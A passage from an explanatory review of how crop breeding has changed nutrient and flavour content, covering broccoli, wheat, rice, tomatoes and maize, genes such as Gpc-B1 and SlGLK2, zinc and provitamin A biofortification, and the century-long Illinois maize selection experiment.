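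For vegetables, the best evidence comes from broccoli. In *Calcium and Magnesium Concentration of Inbred and Hybrid Broccoli Heads*, Farnham, Grusak and Wang (2000) tested whether heavier heads contained less calcium, using 27 commercial hybrids and 19 inbred lines in South Carolina. They did not compare old cultivars with new ones. Among the hybrids, heavier heads did contain less calcium, with correlations of −0.46 in 1996 and −0.69 in 1997. Marathon, the dominant American hybrid, had 32% less calcium than the hybrid Arcadia in 1996 and 39% less in 1997. The inbred lines showed no significant link between head weight and calcium in either year.

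*Mineral Concentration of Broccoli Florets in Relation to Year of Cultivar Release* (Farnham, Keinath and Grusak, 2011) reports on a trial of 14 broccoli cultivars released over 50 years. As in the hybrids, heavier heads had lower concentrations of most minerals. But newer cultivars did not have heavier heads, and mineral concentrations had not changed significantly since 1975.

This fits the formula for a correlated response. Breeders had changed broccoli a great deal but had not made its heads heavier, so the negative correlation between head weight and nutrient concentration would not have lowered nutrient concentration.

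The result also makes it unlikely that breeding caused any fall in broccoli's calcium in the food tables after 1975. The oldest cultivar in the trial had some of the higher mineral concentrations, so an earlier loss is possible, but a single cultivar is weak evidence for one.

### Chinese wheats with more zinc

For *Harvesting more grain zinc of wheat for human health*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) grew 160 historically important Chinese wheat cultivars in one field on the North China Plain. Newer cultivars were shorter, as in other countries, and had larger grains than the earliest ones. Grain zinc ranged from 20.6 to 40.8 mg/kg and rose slightly with year of release.

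Chen and colleagues suggest that early Chinese breeders may have started from parents that were low in zinc. Various studies have found only 20 to 30 mg/kg in one famous parent, Chinese Spring. Crossing such parents with other wheats could raise zinc even if nobody measured it. Larger grains also tended to have higher zinc concentrations in this collection, which is the opposite of what dilution by starch would produce.

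The researchers attribute low zinc more to phosphorus fertiliser. In a separate experiment, grain zinc fell sharply as phosphorus built up in the soil. Available phosphorus in Chinese farmland has more than tripled in three decades, so wheat on Chinese farms could have lost zinc even while the cultivars improved slightly.

A second Chinese trial mostly measured different nutrients from the first, so the two conflict less than they seem to. *Did Wheat Breeding Simultaneously Alter Grain Concentrations of Macro- and Micro-Nutrient* covers 154 cultivars released between 1933 and 2017 (one passage says 145) and 138 landraces, the traditional varieties farmers kept before formal breeding. The cultivars averaged 13% less nitrogen, 11% less phosphorus and 8% less potassium than the landraces. Copper and manganese barely differed.

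Among the cultivars, the link between higher yield and lower concentration was much stronger for some nutrients than for others. Differences in yield accounted for 25% to 36% of the variation in nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium concentrations, but only 2% to 4% of the variation in copper and manganese concentrations.

The researchers then removed the effect of yield to see what else had changed. Copper, nitrogen and phosphorus still declined with year of release, while manganese and potassium showed no trend. They cite earlier work that used this method on the same wheats and found that zinc had risen and iron had fallen. The zinc results are therefore consistent across the two Chinese collections.

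They conclude that breeding "did not alter" manganese and potassium, which is too strong. Breeders produced the higher yields, so any dilution that came with those yields is also an effect of breeding. Removing that dilution from the comparison tests only whether breeders changed the grain in some other way, but people who eat the wheat get the lower concentration whatever the cause.

The cultivars still produced 27% more nitrogen, 32% more phosphorus and 38% more potassium per hectare than the landraces. Breeders had not selected for phosphorus or potassium harvests, so those two gains count as improvements in unmeasured traits.

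### Indian rice and its toxic elements

*Historical shifting in grain mineral density of landmark rice and wheat cultivars* compares 16 rice and 18 wheat cultivars, each of which Indian farmers had grown on more than 5 million hectares. Between the 1960s and 2000s cultivars, rice lost 45% of its calcium, 33% of its zinc and 30% of its iron, without a significant rise in yield. By the 2010s, wheat had lost 30% of its calcium, 27% of its zinc and 19% of its iron, while its yield rose 19%.

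| Element | Rice, 1960s to 2000s (mg/kg) | Wheat, 1960s to 2010s (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.032 to 0.015 |
| Aluminium | 29.3 to 52.1 | 32.6 to 44.6 |
| Lead | 0.051 to 0.037 | 0.045 to 0.012 |
| Sulphur | 473 to 654 | 518 to 1,744 |

The arsenic results are strong evidence that something other than dilution changed the rice. Extra starch would dilute arsenic along with zinc, but arsenic rose about sixteenfold while zinc fell. The researchers cite studies suggesting that high-yielding cereals, especially rice, have become worse at keeping toxic elements out at the roots, but they did not test this in their own plants.

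Nobody had selected for or against any of these elements, and not all of the changes were harmful. Lead fell in both crops, arsenic fell in wheat, and sulphur, which plants use to build protein, rose in both. Consumers would welcome three of the four changes in wheat, but not the rise in aluminium.

The exact sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain. The sixteen rice cultivars span five decades, or about three per decade, so one unusual cultivar could shift an average substantially. The tripling of sulphur in wheat is particularly surprising because sulphur closely tracked protein in the German trial, and wheat protein has not tripled anywhere.

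### Predicting which nutrients fall

The size of the yield gain poorly predicts the size of the zinc loss. Zinc fell by 17% in maize that yielded four times as much, by 20% in American spring wheats that yielded about 76% more, by 27% in Indian wheats that yielded 19% more, and by 33% in Indian rice that yielded no more. If dilution by a larger harvest were the whole explanation, zinc would have fallen most in the maize and least in the rice. The comparison is rough because the trials differed in crop, soil and period, but it shows that zinc loss can't be calculated simply from yield gain.

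Within a single crop, the correlation between yield and a nutrient is a better predictor of how the nutrient will change. It correctly predicted the direction of change for minerals in German wheat and for nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium in Chinese wheat. Broccoli shows that the prediction also requires knowing whether selection changed the trait correlated with the nutrient.

The traits buyers pay for can offset or strengthen that correlation. German breeders limited the fall in protein, while American breeders of soft white wheat probably reduced minerals further. The parent varieties also matter, because wheat bred from low-zinc parents has less zinc to lose.

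Zinc seems more vulnerable than most minerals. It fell in both American winter wheat trials, in both classes of spring wheat at Pullman, in maize and in both Indian crops. It also fell by 29% between the old and new cultivars that Rothamsted grew together. Magnesium, by contrast, held steady in Nebraska, in Chinese maize and in hard red spring wheat.

One possible reason is how wheat moves minerals into its grain. *Wheat mineral nutrient uptake, harvest indices, and grain density* reports that the share of its nutrients that wheat sends to the grain has probably increased with breeding. For most nutrients, cultivars with a higher harvest index also sent a larger share to the grain, but zinc was an exception. So as breeders raised the harvest index, the plant may have sent enough extra magnesium to the grain to match the added starch, but not enough extra zinc.

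Motta-Romero and colleagues also suggest that wheat tightly controls magnesium, manganese and phosphorus because a germinating seed needs them, so selection for yield cannot easily change their levels. This fits their results, but phosphorus fell in the Chinese and Indian wheats, which suggests that the control has limits.

### What the losses mean for diets

A 20% loss of zinc matters more the more wheat someone eats. An adult woman is advised to get 8 mg of zinc a day. Two slices of wholemeal bread, made with 100 grams of flour, would contain 3.4 mg if the flour came from the average historical wheat grown at Pullman and 2.7 mg if it came from the average modern one. The difference is about 8% of the recommended intake, which other foods could easily supply. A woman who eats 400 grams of whole wheat a day would lose 2.7 mg, or a third of the recommended intake, and people who eat that much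 wheat often have few other sources of zinc.

Murphy and colleagues report a larger effect. They calculate that a young woman would need 15.2 slices of modern wholemeal bread to meet her zinc requirement, but only 10.6 slices made from historical wheat. That is 43% more bread, but the calculation uses seven modern and seven historical cultivars that they had picked for high zinc. Comparing averages would reduce the difference to 25%.

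The Indian estimates also show a steeper decline than the grain itself. The researchers calculated that wheat from the 1960s supplied 57% of the recommended zinc and wheat from the 2010s only 26%, a fall of more than half, while the zinc concentration fell by 27%. The rest of the decline comes from other parts of the calculation, which adjusts for how much zinc the body can absorb, and the result depends heavily on that adjustment. For rice, a sixteenfold rise in arsenic would be a more serious concern than the lost zinc if larger trials confirmed it.

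For people who eat white bread, milling affects nutrient intake far more than the age of the cultivar does. Sever reports that refining removed up to 90% of individual nutrients from the Pacific Northwest wheats. If milling removed three quarters of the zinc, 100 grams of white flour would contain about 0.8 mg from the historical wheat and 0.7 mg from the modern one. Wholemeal flour from the modern wheat would have more than three times as much zinc as white flour from the historical one.

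## Genes that link commercial traits to lost protein, minerals and flavour

A side-by-side trial can show that a newer cultivar has less zinc because of its genes, but not which genes or what they do. For a few traits, researchers have found the piece of DNA responsible, switched it off or restored it, and measured what else changed in the plant.

What it takes to reverse a loss depends on how it happened. If the favoured gene itself lowers the other trait (pleiotropy), restoring the old version may sacrifice some of the commercial gain. If the loss comes from a harmful gene nearby that is inherited with the favoured one, breeders can remove it with enough crossing. If a useful variant disappeared because breeders weren't selecting for it, they can cross it back in without giving up much.

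### How Gpc-B1 moves nutrients into wheat grain

As wheat ripens, its leaves yellow and die, and the plant moves nitrogen, zinc and iron from them into the grain. In *A NAC Gene Regulating Senescence Improves Grain Protein, Zinc, and Iron Content in Wheat*, Uauy, Distelfeld and colleagues (2006) identified a gene, Gpc-B1 (also called NAM-B1), that speeds up this process. It encodes a transcription factor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. *Regulation of Zn and Fe transporters by the GPC1 gene* reports that these include genes for the proteins that transport zinc and iron, which helps explain why one gene affects both metals.

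Wild emmer, an ancestor of durum (pasta) wheat and bread wheat, has a working version of the gene. Most modern wheats have a version that doesn't work, so their leaves stay green for longer. This can give the grain more time to grow, but the plant moves less protein and fewer minerals into it.

Modern wheat still has working relatives of Gpc-B1. Uauy and colleagues reduced the activity of the whole gene family with RNA interference, a technique that destroys the RNA copies a cell needs to make a gene's protein. This delayed leaf aging by more than three weeks and lowered the grain's protein, zinc and iron content by over 30%. The review *NAC Transcription Factors in Senescence* adds that more nitrogen, zinc and iron remained in the flag leaf, the uppermost leaf on the stem. The plants had therefore absorbed these nutrients but failed to move them into the grain.

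The 30% figure overstates what ordinary wheat lost when it lost a working copy of Gpc-B1, because the experiment silenced several genes at once. To measure the effect of Gpc-B1 alone, researchers have to put a working copy back into modern wheat.

### Field trials of the working gene

In *Effects of the Chromosome Region Including the Gpc-B1 Locus on Wheat Grain*, Brevis and Dubcovsky (2010) crossed each of six bread wheats and three durum wheats with a wheat that carried the wild emmer segment, then crossed the offspring back to the modern parent six times. Half the DNA came from the donor after the first cross, and each backcross halved that share on average, leaving about 0.8%. They grew the new lines beside their modern parents at three sites in California between 2005 and 2007.

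In the 2005 trial, protein rose 4.7% in bread wheat, from 130.4 to 136.5 grams per kilogram, and 3.1% in durum, from 132.1 to 136.2. Over the whole study, bread wheat with the working gene had 2.8% lighter grains but no significant change in yield per hectare. Its straw also contained less nitrogen at harvest, as one would expect if the gene moves more nitrogen into the grain.

The wild segment also carries Yr36, a gene for resistance to yellow rust. If rust had spread through the plots, Yr36 might have raised yields and hidden any yield loss from Gpc-B1, so Brevis and Dubcovsky kept the plots free of disease. They could not rule out effects from other wild genes on the segment.

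Later trials mostly had similar results. The review *Breeding for increased grain protein and micronutrient content in wheat* covers 25 studies in 40 environments and seven countries. It reports consistent gains in protein, iron and zinc, with only marginal drawbacks.

Breeders in India have been less satisfied with the gene. *Combining high carotenoid, grain protein content and rust resistance in wheat for food and nutritional security* reports that it can reduce yield in some environments and that no commercially released variety carries it, probably because the leaves die too early and the grain shrivels. The claim about varieties is too strong, because Brevis and Dubcovsky took the gene from an existing American cultivar, Glupro. But early ripening is a plausible drawback, since durum lines with the working gene matured 4.7 days sooner at one of the Californian sites.

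Researchers in Punjab tried to reduce that yield loss with chemical treatments. *Application of potassium nitrate and salicylic acid improves grain yield and related traits* reports higher yields from Gpc-B1 wheats after the treatments delayed leaf ageing.

Wheat leaves can stay green for longer without lowering grain protein. *Overexpression of a NAC transcription factor delays leaf senescence and increases grain nitrogen concentration* describes wheat plants with extra activity in TaNAC-S, a gene of the same broad type as Gpc-B1. Their leaves aged later, yet their grain had a higher nitrogen concentration at similar yields.

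The Californian pairs fairly test the gene's own effect, but they do not show whether a high-protein wheat can compete commercially. A line that matches an old parent may still yield less than the newest cultivars. Nasim, Hao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Micronutrient Biofortification in Wheat* that claims of no yield penalty often rest on comparisons with outdated varieties.

### When wheat lost the working version

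Wild emmer has the gene and modern wheats lack it. To test whether modern yield breeding was responsible, Lundström, Leino and Hagenblad (2017), in *Evolutionary history of the NAM-B1 gene in wild and domesticated tetraploid wheat*, looked for two broken versions of the gene in wild plants and landraces. One has a single extra letter of DNA, which scrambles the instructions that follow it. In the other, the whole gene is missing, along with more than 200,000 letters of DNA around it.

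| Wheat | Working version | Extra letter | Gene missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild emmer | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Domesticated emmer | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Durum landraces | 0 | 14 | 1 |

One more wild emmer had two different versions of the gene. None of the durum landraces had the working version, so durum apparently lost it before formal breeding began.

The version with the extra letter probably arose in wild emmer and then spread because it was useful to farmers, perhaps by making the grain larger. Wheats that carry it have unusually similar DNA for at least 141,000 letters on one side of the gene. This happens when selection spreads a variant quickly, before recombination can mix up the DNA around it. But standard statistical tests mostly failed to detect selection, so the evidence for it is mainly that similarity and the low genetic diversity near the gene.

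More recent selection may have completed the loss in bread wheat. Earlier work cited by Lundström and colleagues found the working version in four historical specimens of bread wheat and in traditional spring wheats from Fennoscandia, where quick ripening is an advantage. Asplund, Bergkvist and colleagues (2013), in *Swedish Spring Wheat Varieties with the Rare High Grain Protein Allele of* NAM-B1, grew 40 Swedish varieties and found that those with the working version differed from those without it in leaf ageing and grain minerals.

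Gpc-B1 is a good example of selection lowering nutrients, but it does little to explain the recent declines in side-by-side trials, because bread wheat outside Fennoscandia had probably lost the working version long before Rothamsted switched to short-straw cultivars in 1968. Nasim and colleagues report that many genes, mostly with small effects, control grain iron and zinc, so the later declines may have come from many small changes that are harder to trace.

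### Uniform ripening in tomatoes

Unripe tomatoes of many older varieties have dark green shoulders near the stem. For about 70 years, breeders selected tomatoes whose unripe fruit is pale green all over, because it reddens more evenly and growers can judge its maturity more easily. Ann Powell and colleagues identified the gene responsible in a 2012 paper, reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes*.

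They traced the pale colour to a short stretch of chromosome 10 containing eight genes. One of these, SlGLK2, controls how the fruit develops chloroplasts, the green structures that carry out photosynthesis. Every pale-fruited cultivar they examined had a single extra letter of DNA in this gene, which shortens the gene's protein from 310 amino acids to 80. A single extra letter similarly disables Gpc-B1 in many wheats.

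A green tomato can make up to 20% of its own sugars by photosynthesis, and the rest comes from the leaves. The fruit makes less sugar when its chloroplasts are weaker. Powell and colleagues found 10% more soluble solids, which are mostly sugars, in ripe fruit with the working gene, so the mutation lowers soluble solids by about 9%.

To confirm the cause, the researchers suppressed SlGLK2 in tomatoes with dark shoulders, and the unripe fruit turned pale. They also added related genes from Arabidopsis, a small plant often used in research, to a pale-fruited variety. Its unripe fruit turned dark green all over and, once ripe, had 40% more glucose and fructose and 10–60% more lycopene, the red pigment. Yield, fruit size and ripening time did not change.

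The 40% gain shows how much sugar extra chloroplasts could add, but it is much larger than what breeders lost through the original mutation. The added genes worked throughout the fruit, whereas the tomato's own SlGLK2 is most active near the stem. The 10% difference is a better estimate of that loss.

Breeders who selected tomatoes for pale unripe fruit also made the ripe fruit less sweet, because the same mutation causes both. They could see the colour in the field, but they would have had to test ripe fruit to notice the lower sugar. The mutation is now in most cultivated tomatoes, according to *Solanum lycopersicum GOLDEN 2-LIKE 2 transcription factor affects fruit quality in a light- and auxin-dependent manner*.

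The fruit with the added genes was an even dark green before ripening, which also shows that even colour doesn't require weak chloroplasts. Growers who rely on a pale background to judge maturity might still object.

### Tomato aroma

Much of a tomato's flavour beyond its sugar comes from volatiles, compounds that evaporate easily and reach the nose. For *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor* (2017), Denise Tieman and colleagues sequenced 398 modern, heirloom and wild tomatoes and measured their sugars, acids and volatiles. Smithsonian Magazine reported that tasting panels rated 101 of the varieties. The researchers then looked for chemicals associated with how much people liked a tomato, and for gene variants associated with those chemicals.

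Modern tomato varieties had significantly lower levels of 13 flavour volatiles than heirlooms, according to an extract in Food Politics' *Tomato flavor! Scientists nail it*. Sanwen Huang, one of the researchers, said in FoodNavigator's *Make tomatoes tasty again* (2017) that breeders had focused only on factors such as yield, weight and disease prevention.

That is a little too sweeping. In their commentary *Tomato Flavour*, Wang and Seymour write that breeders do select for sugars and acids, but volatiles received relatively little attention until recently. Buyers gave breeders little reason to change. After the Second World War, growers increasingly sold to distributors instead of directly to consumers, and Harry Klee, another of the researchers, says in The Scientist's *Restoring Tomato Flavor* that growers "simply are not paid for good flavor".

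The pattern of losses supports the explanation that breeders neglected flavour. Wang and Seymour report that modern breeding lost many of the best variants for pleasant volatiles, but not those for volatiles that tomatoes make from carotenoids. Carotenoids also colour the fruit, so breeders kept these variants when they selected for colour.

Lost gene variants cannot explain every decline. Wang and Seymour list beta-ionone and 6-methyl-5-hepten-2-one, which tomatoes make from carotenoids, among the compounds that are lower in modern tomatoes. Both compounds fell even though breeders kept the good variants, so something else, perhaps larger fruit, must also have reduced them.

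David Francis, a tomato breeder at Ohio State University, told PBS that the study did not adequately account for fruit size. He also objected to the idea that heirlooms always taste better, because he had grown bland heirlooms and modern varieties with excellent flavour. The 13 reductions describe differences between groups and do not predict the taste of any one variety.

Shops and distributors can also spoil the flavour of a tomato with good genes by chilling it. According to Wang and Seymour, chilling lowers the tomato's volatiles, and some of the genes needed to make them do not recover when the fruit warms up.

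### Fruit size and sugar

Larger tomatoes tend to contain less sugar per gram. Tieman and colleagues found two regions of DNA, on chromosomes 9 and 11, with variants linked to glucose and fructose levels. Both regions show signs of selection during domestication and later breeding. The researchers concluded that growers and breeders had probably lost the high-sugar variants while choosing ever larger fruit.

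This does not establish whether the genes for large fruit lower sugar directly or lie close to genes that do. Klee also argues that larger fruit contains more water, which would dilute sugar even if no variant had disappeared.

Changing a large tomato's aroma could make it taste sweeter without adding sugar. *Sensory sacrifices when we mass-produce mass produce* describes a study in which consumers rated 66 varieties and found the heirloom Matina twice as sweet as Yellow Jelly Bean, although it had 10% less sugar. Matina had much more of certain volatile aroma compounds, which people apparently perceive as sweetness.

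A plant needs very little material to make these compounds. Wang and Seymour reproduce a list that puts beta-ionone at 4 parts per billion, or 0.4 micrograms in a 100-gram tomato. Tripling that would take only 0.8 micrograms more, so breeders should be able to restore much of the aroma without making the fruit smaller.

The variants are also available. In an earlier study of heirloom tomatoes, Tieman and others found that the amounts of some volatiles varied up to 3,000-fold between cultivars. This surprised them because two periods of domestication had reduced the tomato's genetic diversity.

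### Neighbouring genes and other side effects

Wheat breeders took a gene called Pch1 from a wild grass to protect wheat from eyespot, a fungal disease of the stem. The gene came on a large piece of chromosome that also lowered yield and raised grain protein. In *Yield reduction historically associated with the Aegilops ventricosa 7DV introgression is genetically and physically distinct from Pch1*, Pasquariello, Berry and colleagues (2019) mapped both effects to places away from the resistance gene. Breeders can therefore look for plants in which recombination has kept Pch1 and removed the DNA that lowers yield.

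Selecting for better flavour can also have side effects. Some compounds that protect tomatoes from disease, including steroidal glycoalkaloids and guaiacol, taste unpleasant. *Unintended Consequences of Plant Domestication* (2024) suggests that people who selected tastier fruit may have weakened the plant's defences.

Breeding tomatoes for longer shelf life has more clearly worsened other traits. Many breeders use a mutation called *rin*, which makes the fruit firmer and slower to ripen. Wang and Seymour write that hybrids with *rin* often have poor flavour, incomplete colour and lower nutritional value, because the mutation interferes with ripening as a whole. Researchers have since found a way to slow softening separately, which should reduce the need for *rin*.

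### Which losses breeders can undo

| Loss | Cause | Likely cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat protein, zinc and iron (Gpc-B1) | Direct effect of a broken gene | Earlier ripening and slightly lighter grain, with little or no loss of yield in most trials |
| Tomato sugar and lycopene (uniform ripening) | Direct effect of a broken gene | Unripe fruit is no longer pale green |
| Tomato flavour and colour (*rin*) | Direct effect of a mutation | Possibly none, if breeders slow softening another way |
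| Tomato aroma | Mostly variants lost by neglect | Probably very small |
| Tomato sugar (larger fruit) | Direct effect, neighbouring genes or both | Uncertain |
| Wheat yield (eyespot resistance) | Neighbouring DNA | None for resistance, but perhaps the extra protein |

A direct effect is not necessarily permanent. The severity of the trade-off depends on how much the commercial trait relies on that gene and whether another gene can do the same job. The age of a loss also matters little. Wheat probably began losing Gpc-B1 thousands of years ago, yet breeders can restore it with ordinary crosses because wild emmer survives. If wild emmer and the few domesticated wheats with the gene had died out, crossing could not have recovered it. Seed collections therefore help determine which losses remain reversible.

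Gene editing can change a crop without bringing in neighbouring DNA from another plant. Huang's team identified "sugar brake" genes, which limit how much sugar a tomato accumulates. Huang told ZME Science that the discovery makes it possible to breed sweeter tomatoes without reducing fruit size or yield, and that these tomatoes could reach shops within three to five years. If this holds in commercial crops, the link between large fruit and low sugar comes from particular genes and is not a fixed limit.

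Wheat minerals are a harder target because many genes affect them. Nasim and colleagues list gene editing among the emerging technologies for raising zinc and iron, along with methods that select on many genes at once.

Growers may not want the flavour variants even if breeders know which ones to restore. Six years after Tieman and colleagues published their map of flavour genes, Kaur, Abugu and Tieman still described the poor flavour of commercial tomatoes as a major cause of consumer dissatisfaction (*The dissection of tomato flavor*, 2023).

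## What happens when breeders also select for the nutrient

If nutrient concentrations fell because breeders didn't measure them, measuring a nutrient and selecting for it should stop the decline. Any yield lost as a result indicates how strong the trade-off is between yield and that nutrient. Breeders have selected for zinc in wheat and vitamin A in maize as part of biofortification, which means deliberately raising a crop's nutrient concentration by breeding or fertiliser. A maize experiment that began in 1896 and the breeding of American dairy cows provide longer records.

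### Wheat bred for zinc

*Grain zinc, iron and protein concentrations of contemporary wheat cultivars fall short* pools 243 field studies from 41 countries. It shows that nutrients declined as yields rose after 1960, with iron falling faster than zinc. It also compares ordinary bread wheats with cultivars bred for high zinc.

| Measure | Ordinary cultivars | Zinc-bred cultivars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
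| Median yield (tonnes per hectare) | 3.13 | 3.35 | +7% |
| Median zinc (mg/kg) | 29.8 | 35.3 | +18.5% |
| Median iron (mg/kg) | 34.0 | 40.8 | +20% |
| Median protein | 11.7% | 14.0% | +19.7% |
| Samples above the zinc target | 24.0% | 44.7% | |
| Samples above the iron target | 1.4% | 2.0% | |

HarvestPlus, an international biofortification programme, set the targets at 38 mg/kg of zinc and 59 mg/kg of iron, levels meant to supply 30% of people's requirements.

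Breeders appear to have gained zinc without giving anything up. An 18.5% gain would reverse a loss of about 16%, close to what American winter wheats lost over 80 years. The extra iron is probably a side effect of selecting for zinc, since the two rose and fell together in 73% of the studies that compared different bread wheats. But the median for iron is still 31% below its target, and no breeder has yet released a wheat bred specifically for iron.

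The yield advantage is much less secure. The analysis describes the comparison cultivars only as "non-biofortified" and doesn't give their release dates. High-zinc wheats are recent, so the comparison cultivars may be older. In the German trial of 282 wheats, yield rose by roughly 0.35% a year. At that rate, a new wheat would yield 7% more than one 20 years older even if breeding for zinc had no effect on yield. Where yields rise by 1% a year, an age difference of seven years would produce the same gap. The result shows that wheats can have more zinc and still yield well, but a fair test of how breeding for zinc affects yield would use ordinary cultivars of the same age.

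The medians also come from unequal sets of studies, such as six of ordinary wheat and eight of zinc-bred wheat for protein. Higher yield went with significantly lower protein in 62% of the studies comparing different wheats, so it would be surprising if breeders had raised protein by a fifth and yield by 7% while selecting for zinc. Some of the zinc-bred wheats may have grown in better conditions.

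The size of the zinc gain also depends on which wheats the zinc-bred ones are compared with. The median for all bread wheat samples in the analysis was 34.4 mg/kg, only slightly below the zinc-bred median of 35.3. That larger pool includes landraces and wheat that received zinc fertiliser, so it isn't a proper control, but the small difference suggests that the ordinary wheats in the comparison were low in zinc.

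People may also absorb less of the extra zinc than the percentages imply, because zinc-bred wheat had slightly, though not significantly, more phytate. The ratio of phytate to zinc, calculated from the published medians, fell by only about 9%.

Fertiliser can raise grain zinc more than breeding has so far. Among released bread wheats, 28.5% of results exceeded the target without zinc fertiliser, compared with 66.4% with it. Spraying zinc on the leaves raised grain zinc by 54% over standard fertiliser. Wheats bred for high zinc responded to fertiliser as well as ordinary ones did, so growers can combine the two methods. With breeding, though, farmers don't have to buy and apply zinc every season.

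### Moving zinc into CIMMYT's main wheats

The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) supplies wheat lines to national breeding programmes. *Assessing Genetic Diversity to Breed Competitive Biofortified Wheat* (Velu et al., 2019) describes how CIMMYT's breeders used landraces and wild relatives to raise zinc levels. In one method, breeders cross durum or emmer wheat with goatgrass, the wild grass that gave bread wheat its third set of chromosomes, and then cross the resulting synthetic wheat with high-yielding lines. The pedigree of Zinc Shakthi, a variety released in India in 2014, includes both a synthetic wheat and PBW343, a popular Indian cultivar.

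Wild DNA can be hard to use because some pieces of wild chromosome don't recombine with wheat chromosomes. Breeders then cannot easily separate a useful gene from harmful genes near it, although they could do so with the eyespot resistance gene.

CIMMYT first bred for zinc in a separate programme alongside its main one, which concentrated on yield. *Transition From Targeted Breeding to Mainstreaming of Biofortification Traits* (Virk, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) calls this targeted breeding. Mainstreaming instead makes zinc a standard goal of the main programme, so that new wheats have more zinc by default. CIMMYT sends sets of lines to India and Pakistan, where breeders test them at several sites and shortlist those with at least 6 mg/kg more zinc, half the original goal of 12 mg/kg. The best then enter the official trials used to decide which varieties a country releases.

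*Genome-Wide Association Mapping Identifies Key Genomic Regions for Grain Zinc and Iron* reports that lines from the zinc programme had 6.7% to 13.2% more zinc than lines from the main programme. This gap is smaller than the one in the pooled comparison, and the comparison is closer because both groups came from the same centre. By 2021, CIMMYT's zinc breeding had led to more than 20 varieties, which reached over 2.2 million households in the 2020–21 season.

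This comparison covered zinc and iron, so it doesn't show how much the extra zinc reduced yield. Chen and colleagues found gains of 6.5 to 10 mg/kg over local cultivars in other trials, but still listed yield loss among the method's uncertainties.

The yield loss is clearer at much higher zinc concentrations. *The 4T and 7T introgressions from Amblyopyrum muticum* describes an experiment that put chromosome segments from two wild relatives into Malawian wheats. About a tenth of the resulting lines contained 70 to 80 mg/kg of zinc, roughly twice the target, and all of these yielded less than the 3,000 kg per hectare expected of the local cultivars. The line with the most promising balance of yield and minerals produced 2,889 kg per hectare, about 4% below that figure.

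High zinc may not be the reason for the lower yields. The researchers had crossed the lines with Malawian wheat only twice, so about a quarter of the lines' genetic background still came from wheats unsuited to Malawi. Further crosses would show whether yields recover as that DNA is replaced.

Some genes seem to raise zinc without this problem. *Genomics for next‐generation wheat breeding* describes a region of wild emmer DNA that increased grain zinc without reducing yield components, such as the number and weight of grains. A full yield trial in modern bread wheat would be a stronger test, because a plant can do well on each component and still yield poorly in the field.

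### Provitamin A in tropical maize

Orange maize contains provitamin A, a group of pigments from which the body makes vitamin A. In *Concurrent enhancement of provitamin A and yield in tropical maize hybrids*, Menkir, Dieng and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a breeding programme in Nigeria had raised provitamin A levels. They used trials from 2010 to 2021 that included 124 hybrids bred for provitamin A and eight cultivars for comparison. They estimated genetic progress by adjusting for differences between trials and fitting a line to the hybrids' performance against the year each first entered the trials.

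| Trait | Change per year | Percentage change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Provitamin A | +0.166 µg/g | +2.05% |
| Beta-carotene | +0.182 µg/g | +3.54% |
| Beta-cryptoxanthin | −0.054 µg/g | −1.09% |
| Grain yield | +77 kg per hectare | +1.88% |

Over the 11 years between the first and last groups of hybrids, these rates add up to about 1.8 µg/g of provitamin A and 850 kg of grain per hectare. The breeders therefore improved both traits at once, across environments that ranged from very poor to very productive. Menkir and colleagues also cite work on wheat in which yield, zinc and iron all rose when breeders selected for them together.

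Selecting for provitamin A may still have slowed the yield gain. Other programmes for similar maize gained 66 to 143 kg per hectare a year, so 77 kg is normal but near the lower end. In the earlier worked example, holding zinc steady reduced the yield gain by 9%. If selecting for provitamin A had the same effect, the programme would otherwise have gained about 85 kg a year. Other programmes' gains vary by more than a factor of two, so comparing against them could not reveal a difference of 8 kg. A parallel programme that started from the same parents and selected only for yield could reveal it.

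Comparisons with commercial hybrids also need care. Menkir and colleagues highlight 23 hybrids with 54% to 95% more provitamin A and 10% to 30% more yield than the best commercial hybrid. But they picked these 23 after seeing the results, which favours hybrids that happened to do well in the trials. The best 30% of the hybrids tested for at least two years yielded on average only 4% more than commercial hybrids.

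Beta-cryptoxanthin fell even though the breeders measured it. They calculated provitamin A as:

provitamin A = beta-carotene + ½ × (beta-cryptoxanthin + alpha-carotene)

The body can make two molecules of vitamin A from one molecule of beta-carotene but only one from a molecule of either of the other two pigments, so each of those counts half as much towards the score. Maize makes beta-cryptoxanthin from beta-carotene, so plants that convert less of their beta-carotene score higher, and selecting for the score favours those plants.

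The formula probably undervalues beta-cryptoxanthin. Menkir and colleagues report that people absorb it better than beta-carotene and that it lasts longer in stored grain and flour. They recommend that breeders try to raise it too. The loss of beta-cryptoxanthin was small compared with the gain in beta-carotene, but it shows that measuring a nutrient protects it only to the extent that it counts in the selection score.

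### A century of selection for protein and oil

The longest test of selection for grain composition began at the University of Illinois in 1896. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, C. G. Hopkins analysed ears of Burr's White maize and started one strain from those with the most protein and another from those with the least. The experimenters continued this selection every generation and also selected separate strains for high and low oil.

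Protein responded quickly to selection. *The Effects of Selection* (1915), an early report on the experiment, shows that within 17 years it rose from 10.9% to 14.83% in the high strain and fell to 7.71% in the low strain. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that after 100 generations, the high strain contained 32% protein and the low strain 4%. Oil started at 4% to 6% and reached 20% in the high-oil strain and 1% in the low-oil strain.

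After 47 rounds of selection, the experimenters took part of each protein strain and began selecting in the opposite direction. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* gives the protein levels of the four resulting strains:

| Direction of selection | Protein |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 30% |
| High, then low | 7% |
| Low throughout | 4% |
| Low, then high | 15% |

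Both reversed strains crossed the original protein level of 10.9%. The genetic variants needed to raise protein had therefore survived 47 generations of selection against them, in a population that received no new plants from outside. This is encouraging for traits that breeders merely neglected, because neglect is weaker than deliberate selection, although genetic drift can still eliminate a variant.

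The response lasted so long partly because many genes affect these traits. In a later cross between the high- and low-oil strains, at least 50 regions of DNA contributed to the difference, and none accounted for more than 2% of it (summarised in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*). Selection takes a long time to use up so many small effects. The high strains were still responding after 100 generations, but the low strains eventually stopped. By then, oil was close to zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that protein had reached the minimum a seed needs to survive.

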